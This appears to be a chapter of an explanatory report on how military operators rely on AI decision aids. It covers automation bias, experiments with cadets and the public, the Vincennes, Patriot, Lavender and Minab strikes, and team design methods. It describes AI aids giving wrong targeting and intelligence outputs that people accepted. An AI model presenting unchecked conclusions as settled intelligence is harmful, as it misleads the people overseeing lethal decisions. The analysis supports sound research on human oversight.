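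The aid receives no radio messages for any track, so the crew can learn this before the watch instead of reading it each time. *Transparent systems, opaque results* offers some support for this, since people followed an aid more and performed better when the instructions beforehand explained what it took into account. An operator who knows that the aid receives no radio messages can connect the label "Left airliners' route" with the diversion.

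If the operator has not looked at a new "Hostile?" label within a few seconds, the track symbol could blink. The eye-tracker would count a glance at the symbol as success, even if the operator had not read the text.

The four lines that appear at once contain 13 words, which take a little over three seconds to read at about four words a second. An operator with ten tracks a minute has six seconds for each, so reading would use more than half the time available. At that pace, the designer could show only a label for distant tracks and keep the full text for those close to the coast.

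## When do operators accept wrong advice or reject correct advice?

Once "Hostile?" appears beside a track, the radar operator accepts or rejects the label, and the label is either right or wrong. That gives four outcomes:

| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct decision | Error, perhaps from automation bias |
| **Operator rejects** | Error, perhaps from algorithm aversion | Correct decision |

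Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less. A single error doesn't prove either. If an aid is right 90% of the time and the operator has no other evidence, accepting its label is sensible, even if that label turns out to be wrong.

The table leaves out cases where the aid gives no advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation gave no alert. If the aid never marks a hostile aircraft, the operator has no label to reject and may not look at the track.

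### How suspicious should an operator be?

The radar aid labels 90 of 100 tracks correctly. Because there are only two possible labels, an operator who rejects a wrong label ends up with the right one.

| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right by accepting | Right by rejecting | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 95% | 60% | 85.5 | 4 | 89.5 |
| 95% | 40% | 85.5 | 6 | 91.5 |
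| 90% | 40% | 81 | 6 | 87 |

The operator in the second row catches four of the aid's ten errors but still does slightly worse than the aid alone. Catching two more errors would raise the total to 91.5. But if the operator catches them by becoming more suspicious of all the aid's advice, and so accepts only 90% of its correct advice, the total drops to 87.

If p is the share of advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice that the operator accepts and w the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, the operator beats the aid when:

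(1 − w) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

For the radar aid, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the operator has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct advice. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the figure is only 1.5. General suspicion therefore does more harm as aids improve. Accurate aids also seem to make wrong advice harder to resist. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

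These totals count every error equally, which a commander would not do. Labelling an airliner hostile could kill hundreds of passengers, and labelling an attacker friendly could lose a ship. A commander could reasonably accept a lower total in exchange for fewer of the worse errors.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how 9,000 adults responded to advice in a simple military task. The participants came from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft in a set of pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

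Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The survey also said that the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" sources were no more accurate than the others. Because participants had no chance to learn how good the aid was, the experiment measured how they responded to its reputation.

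Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. This rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. On this account, people with no background are averse to AI, those with a little rely on it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about the right amount.

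How often people changed their answers doesn't by itself show that they were averse to advice. Changing an answer is an error only if the first answer was right. The best-informed people also changed their answers less often than the supposedly averse ones, so by this measure they would be the most averse.

Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in an appendix, which examines whether each change made the answer right or wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes after AI advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with more. This suggests that background knowledge helped them choose when to follow the AI. The analysis leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it cannot show how much correct advice people rejected.

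It is also hard to call these participants biased because they did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct out of five (53%). Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source described as well trained. Participants seemed to take their own ability into account. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

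### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
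|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, "extensively tested" source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

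The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates without reconciling them, but the cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source was, which made almost no difference to the public. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst.

The percentages for the two kinds of error are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The difference is statistically significant.

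The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections, which would mean cadets turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet was already right, received matching advice and kept the same answer. If so, neither the near-identical figures for the two groups nor the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is much evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's first answer.

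### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and their average score for AI background was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public.

Skill at the task is at least as good an explanation. A cadet who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape has a reason to reject the advice that someone who is guessing lacks. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for skill, because five practice rounds measure it only roughly. Someone who guesses every time has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

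The same statistical model also provides some evidence against the idea that AI education protected the cadets. If it had, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but the model showed no significant link. The background score is crude, though, and a course could teach habits of checking that a quiz would not measure.

The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By then, many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is true of identifying the aircraft in the pictures, but the experiment tested how people react to advice from an AI, and those reactions could well have changed.

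The cadets and the public sample differed in more than training. West Point selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the public sample. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, whereas the public leaned the other way. Training was not assigned at random, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from the kind of person who goes to West Point. A much better test would give half the cadets an AI course before the task and the other half the same course afterwards.

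### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and relied on their own judgment.

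The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version, in which the crew misread correct information rather than rejected a clear recommendation. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led the crew to distort the data. A display that made the climb obvious might have prevented the error.

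Patriot missile crews accepted wrong advice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

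The inquiry found several causes. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited the crew's view of the wider air picture. Training had also taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which the practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

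Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, which might have been saved by telling them to trust it less. The Patriot case also complicates the argument from West Point, because military training can increase reliance on wrong advice as well as reduce it.

### Gaza

Israel has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, during its war in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues describe them as decision aids that generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how much the recommendations were checked.

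In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported the testimony of unnamed intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a person it had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

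In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. This doesn't settle the question, because a commander can accept a low level of confidence while officers also review quickly. Neither the officers' testimony nor the military's denial can show how long a typical review took. The system's logs might, if they record when an officer opened and approved each target.

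If the officers' account is accurate, the error came mainly from the procedure, and more attentive reviewers would have made little difference. Checking that the target is a man can reveal that the system has wrongly selected a woman, but not that it has mistaken a civilian man for a fighter. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's automation bias from an organisation's instruction to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants.

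### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts go up to nearly 200. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to journalists, often anonymously.

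The best-supported part of the story concerns old data. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official targeting database. People familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that colleagues reviewed the building several more times without updating the database (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

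The role of the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform, is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's technology was one of several preventable failures. Military personnel had apparently expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

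The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this shows that software chose by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says that people make the final decisions about what to strike. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Human responsibility is compatible with the finding of overreliance, because relying too much on a machine is also a human error.

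The missing detail is what the reviewers saw and did. Different answers would point to quite different errors:

| If the reviewers... | The error was... |
|---|---|
| Had recent images of the school and still accepted the military label | Accepting wrong advice that they could have checked |
| Saw only the old record | A failure to get current information to the people deciding |
| Expected Maven to warn them about old records, and took silence as reassurance | An error of omission |
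| Never examined this site individually | The absence of a human check |

Staff reportedly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, which suggests an error of omission, but the report is second-hand. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.

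Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but better image recognition might not have prevented the strike at Minab, where the problem was an old record of what the building was used for. A line such as "Last image: 2019" beside the target might have helped more, because a targeting officer who sees that an image is seven years old can ask for a new one. Showing the age of a report made people more complacent in the RoboLeader experiments, but that was because they could do nothing with the information.

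### How long did anyone look?

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Cooper has said that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds. This official claim about processing speed does not show how long a person spent on each target.

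The number of strikes does not show how long staff spent reviewing the site at Minab either. If 50 reviewers each worked an eight-hour shift to check 1,000 targets in a day, they would have 24 minutes for each target, while five reviewers would have less than two and a half. These staff numbers are invented. Staff could also have reviewed many of the targets months before the war, or relied on reviews from years earlier. An investigator would need to know who examined the Minab site, when and for how long.

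In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The inquiry into the school strike in Minab, Iran, might provide evidence on this, but Pentagon officials intend to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

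At the time of the strike, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Military Times says ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei and AI in the hands of the military* (2026). Findings about Claude's behavior might not apply to its replacement, though old records would remain a problem with any model.

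Central Command has tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. This could work if the second check uses evidence that the first did not have. The school at Minab had its own website, so even a simple search might have raised a doubt. A second model that uses the same outdated database would probably repeat the error.

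### A false report that analysts caught

In another recent case, staff did catch an AI's error, but only at the last moment. The Czech television report *Americká armáda už masivně využívá AI. A chybuje* (ČT24) relays CNN's account. An American analyst gave a chatbot information from the cargo list of a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. Using public and classified sources, the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying material for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used another AI tool to format the claim as a standard military report and sent it up the chain of command.

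Officers planned to board the ship. Marines were getting ready and fighter jets were in the air when senior officers cancelled the operation. Other analysts had gone back to the original intelligence and found the claim completely false. The second AI tool had added no evidence, but it had made the claim look like an ordinary intelligence report.

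## How do operators and machines depend on each other?

In the case of the Chinese-flagged ship, the chatbot depended on an analyst for the cargo list, and the officers who planned the boarding depended on other analysts to check the chatbot's claim. Researchers call this joint activity, a series of actions in which what one party does depends on what another does. Herbert Clark, who studied joint activity in language, contrasted playing a solo with playing a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in a duet the pianist must also follow the other player and be easy to follow.

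### What people expect of each other

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four things that people need for joint activity:

- **An agreement to work together**, often unspoken, which they call the Basic Compact. It includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out.
- **Predictability**, so that each person can plan around what the others will do.
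- **Directability**, so that people can change each other's actions when conditions change.
- **Common ground**, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that they share, which they have to keep repairing.

During an Army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. The display gave everyone the same information but did not show who had seen it.

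The paper's ten challenges apply these needs to machines. One is that a machine should signal trouble before it fails. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit, and they must then take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues think these tend to sound too early or too late. A radar aid has the same problem as the autopilot if it keeps labelling tracks at full speed while its height readings get worse.

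Some of the challenges conflict. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder to predict. The last challenge is to limit the time and effort that coordination takes, including signals and mutual checks.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable machine that could fully enter into a Basic Compact. Language models can now discuss goals and promise to report problems, but that promise is useful only if the software actually monitors for problems.

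### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed these ideas into a method for engineers. The method starts from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine each need, or could benefit from, the other. They object to the usual practice of dividing a job into tasks and giving each one to a person or a machine, because it leaves out the coordination between them.

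Interdependence is "hard" when one party cannot do the job without the other and "soft" when help only improves the result. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain provides soft support. Johnson and colleagues suggest from their own observations that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage this optional help.

Meeting one need can create another. A blind person needs a guide dog to navigate, but then also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The method therefore asks designers to support three things, in both directions:

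- **Observability:** each party can see what matters about the other's status and its view of the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, through anything from a command to a warning.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already called for observability and directability in *How to make automated systems team players*. Johnson and colleagues add that a designer should provide enough of each for the chosen way of working, rather than as much as possible. That fits the transparency experiments, in which extra information sometimes made decisions worse.

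### Planning an air route

Interdependence analysis is the part of the method that identifies what the interface needs. Suppose an operator and a planning aid have to route a transport helicopter past enemy air defences. The designer first divides the job into parts and lists the capacities each part needs, such as knowledge, skill or time. The designer then considers who could perform each part, with the other in support, and rates both with four colours:

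| Rating | Performing the part | Supporting the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help, or the part will fail |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For the helicopter, the analysis might look like this (the ratings are invented):

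| Part of the job | Capacity needed | Aid performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Aid supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the air defences | Current reports of their positions | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Calculate possible routes | Fast calculation with terrain, fuel and radar range | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Choose a route | Knowledge of the commander's aim and acceptable risk | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
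| Watch for new threats in flight | Constant attention to reports | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

In the first row, the operator and the aid can catch each other's mistakes, because the aid's database may be out of date and the operator may have missed a report. The operator cannot usefully help with thousands of route calculations, so the designer leaves those to the aid. In the third row, the aid can rank routes by fuel and exposure to radar, but it has no information about how much risk the commander will accept.

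The designer then picks the arrangements to support and works out what the interface must carry:

| Arrangement | What the operator must see | What the operator must be able to predict | What the operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marks air defences, operator corrects them | Age and source of each report | Aid flags every report older than six hours | Position of any site |
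| Aid calculates routes, operator chooses | Fuel, arrival time and exposure for each route | Aid lists every route it has ruled out | Limits on fuel, time and risk |
| Aid watches for new threats, operator approves changes | The threat and the stretch of route it affects | Aid proposes a new route but never sends it to the crew | The proposed route |

Suppose a missile launcher moved overnight, and the operator heard about it at the morning briefing. If the interface only lets the operator accept or reject routes, the aid will keep calculating them from the old position, no matter how many the operator rejects. If the operator can move the launcher on the map, one correction fixes all the later routes. As with the guide dog, this creates a new need, because those routes now depend on the operator's entry. The map should therefore show who moved the launcher and when.

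The ratings can also change during a mission, for instance when the operator becomes overloaded. This change is one reason to let the level of autonomy vary too.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA contest in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a delayed connection. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first automated the grasp with a recorded script, which often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. They then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. In the contest, only half of the 50 scripts in the hose task ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

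Their team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The result shows that the method can work on a difficult problem. It doesn't show how much the method contributed to the win, because the teams also differed in skill and software, and the winners had put great effort into the robot's walking.

### Fourteen rules for designers

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer a set of rules of thumb for the same purpose. The US Air Force funded the work. The researchers reviewed 120 articles, drew up a set of requirements, and revised them after eight practitioners had used them on five designs. Thirteen other practitioners then each used the new version to rate two technologies, and their comments led to further changes. The resulting 14 heuristics support five functions:

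| Function | What the heuristics require |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to tell apart, and arrange data so that patterns stand out |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to the complexity of the situation, and show data beside past values and forecasts |
| Adapting | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary, let people take full control, and leave them time to do more of the work themselves |
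| Shifting perspective | Show the overview and the details together, and make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain the system in general and each decision in particular, show its current mode, make it predictable, and reveal where it is out of step with the world |

The rule about interruptions comes with a scale of assertiveness that runs from showing nothing to recommending to taking control. Software that filters information counts as at least moderately assertive, even if it never recommends anything.

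The last rule is that the display should help people compare the data the machine uses with the data available elsewhere, because a machine cannot reliably detect its own misunderstandings.

Practitioners have commented on how clear and usable the heuristics are, but this does not show that following them leads to better decisions. Jalaeian and colleagues themselves call for tests of whether it does. Some of the heuristics also go beyond the existing evidence, especially the requirement to explain every decision, since explanations have often failed to help people catch errors. For now, the heuristics are most useful as a list of questions to ask about a design.

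### Better than either alone

Complementarity means that a team outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses performance as a loss L, a measure of error. The condition is then:

L(team) < the smaller of L(person) and L(machine)

In the radar case, the operator alone is wrong on 20% of tracks and the aid alone on 10%. If they are wrong on 13% when working together, the aid has helped the operator, but the team still does worse than the aid alone.

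Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result augmentation and reserve "synergy" for a team that beats both. Their meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly:

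g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
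| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In decision tasks, people chose from fixed options, as the radar operator does, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Teams showed a gain in creation tasks. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

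The last two rows matter most for military aids. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The procedure may also explain part of the pattern, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Where the AI was better, they therefore had to accept nearly all its good advice to match it. As military aids improve, more of them will fall into the group where the AI is better than people.

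The experiments behind these averages differed greatly. Many also measured only overall accuracy, which counts a serious error the same as a minor one. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to the results.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Almost none of the studies overlapped with the earlier set. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

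The new analysis links better results to dividing the work between people and AI, for example by giving them different subtasks. This link is tentative, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The earlier analysis included only three experiments in which the researchers had divided the work in advance, too few for a conclusion. Unlike the earlier analysis, the new one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone, so it does not show that teams did better than AI alone.

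Automation introduces its own errors. A second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper after reading it, though Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the disagreements to papers the agent could not open. Neither meta-analysis shows how teams change as people gain experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments to test this.

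### Knowing different things

A team can outperform both its members only if they make different mistakes. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists four possible sources of complementarity: differences in information, objectives, models of the world and ability to produce an output. In the air-route example, the operator has news about the launcher that the aid lacks. Their objectives may also differ, since the aid plans routes to save fuel while the operator may care more about arriving before dawn.

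An operator who has information the aid lacks also has to recognise when it matters. Suppose 10 of 100 radar tracks have a relevant radio message, which only the operator receives. The aid labels 4 of those 10 tracks correctly and 86 of the other 90, for a total of 90. If the operator overrules the aid only on the basis of the messages and gets 9 of those 10 tracks right, the total rises to 95. The operator knows which labels to question because those tracks have messages. An operator who sees only the same radar data as the aid has no such signal and may overrule correct labels as readily as wrong ones.

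Engineers could remove this advantage by feeding the radio messages into the aid. That might be the better design, but the operator's judgment would then add less, and human review would need another justification, such as responsibility or unusual situations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much useful information one party has that the other's decisions do not use. Designers could use this measure to decide which information to share and which decisions to leave to a person.

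By exchanging information, the operator and the aid can also reach an answer that neither started with. For example, the aid might suggest that an aircraft is hostile while the operator thinks it is friendly. After comparing its flight path with the radio log, the operator might decide that it is civilian.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, concludes that people and machines cannot fully share an understanding of their work, and do not need to. The operator needs to know that the aid receives no radio messages, but not how it processes every radar echo.

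### Is the machine a teammate?

Roboticists and armed forces often describe machines as teammates. Johnson and colleagues defend the idea because it makes engineers plan for coordination as well as independence. The hose script illustrates the benefit, since the more automated version performed worse until the operator could inspect and correct it.

Critics object that calling a machine a teammate encourages people to expect too much of it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a prominent opponent of the metaphor, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools that people control. Klein and colleagues want machines to be team players but give reasons for similar caution. People often predict a colleague's behaviour by imagining what they would think in that person's place, and this works poorly with machines. Klein and colleagues also expected that a future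 machine might join a team only as a young child or a novice can, taking instructions literally and missing nuances.

Before the school strike at Minab, staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, as an experienced colleague might have done without being asked. An interface that listed what Maven did not check could have corrected this expectation, though there is no evidence that the word "teammate" created it.

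The other objection is that sharing blame with a machine leaves some of it with nobody, because a military court can punish an officer for negligence but cannot punish software. Defenders can reply that teams often have unequal members, and that a ship's captain remains responsible for a navigator's work. But the captain can question the navigator, who also has a career to lose. Jalaeian and colleagues hold people responsible for the outcome even while automation is in control, and conclude that people must be able to take over fully. They also warn that overloaded operators may be blamed for actions they had no real chance to control.

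Engineers can meet every requirement in the air-route tables without calling the aid a teammate, so the coordination benefits do not depend on the word. Researchers could test the word's effect by giving two groups of operators the same aid, describing it as a teammate to one group and as a tool to the other, and comparing how much wrong advice each group accepts.

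## How does adaptive autonomy decide who does what?

Adaptive autonomy changes a system's level of autonomy while the operator is working. An operator who chooses a helicopter's route at the start of a mission may be too busy to do so an hour later, and a fixed level of autonomy has to suit both situations. Designers of adaptive systems therefore need rules for when to change the level, which task to transfer between operator and system, and how to give the task back.

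### What a fixed level costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared different amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took on a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. In its simplest form:

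τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If every step up in automation improved performance, τ would be 1. If every step up made it worse, τ would be −1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported load | 12 | −0.24 |
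| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. The reduction in load narrowly missed statistical significance. The method uses only rankings, so it cannot show how much worse people did after a failure.

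The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90, but the individual results indicate that only two of the six measured such performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four give little support to the general pattern. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no loss. Only one measured how people coped after a failure, so the four experiments provide little evidence about how professionals cope then.

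The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full simulator with varying amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on load and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the automation that guided the crews kept working, so nobody had to cope without it. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered rather than their current values. Crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, and the sample may have been too small to reveal an effect on performance. The first objection is the most serious, because help with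 a procedure could well make a plant fault easier to handle. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the pattern applies to complex work.

If it applies to military operators, a designer who keeps the level of autonomy constant has to trade performance when the aid works against performance when it fails. Varying the level might reduce that trade-off by giving operators help when they are busy and practice when they are not.

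### Who starts the change

In adaptive autonomy the system starts a change in who does what, and in adaptable autonomy the operator does. A mixed arrangement, often called hybrid, lets either start the change within set limits. The line between these arrangements and fixed automation is less clear. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, count an ordinary autopilot as fixed, although the pilot can switch it on and off.

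Adaptable autonomy keeps the operator in charge and makes changes easy to predict. But operators must notice when they need help, choose what to hand over and give the instruction. Vogl and colleagues note that this adds work for pilots who are already overtaxed. Similarly, a radar operator handling ten tracks a minute may be too busy to ask for help with them.

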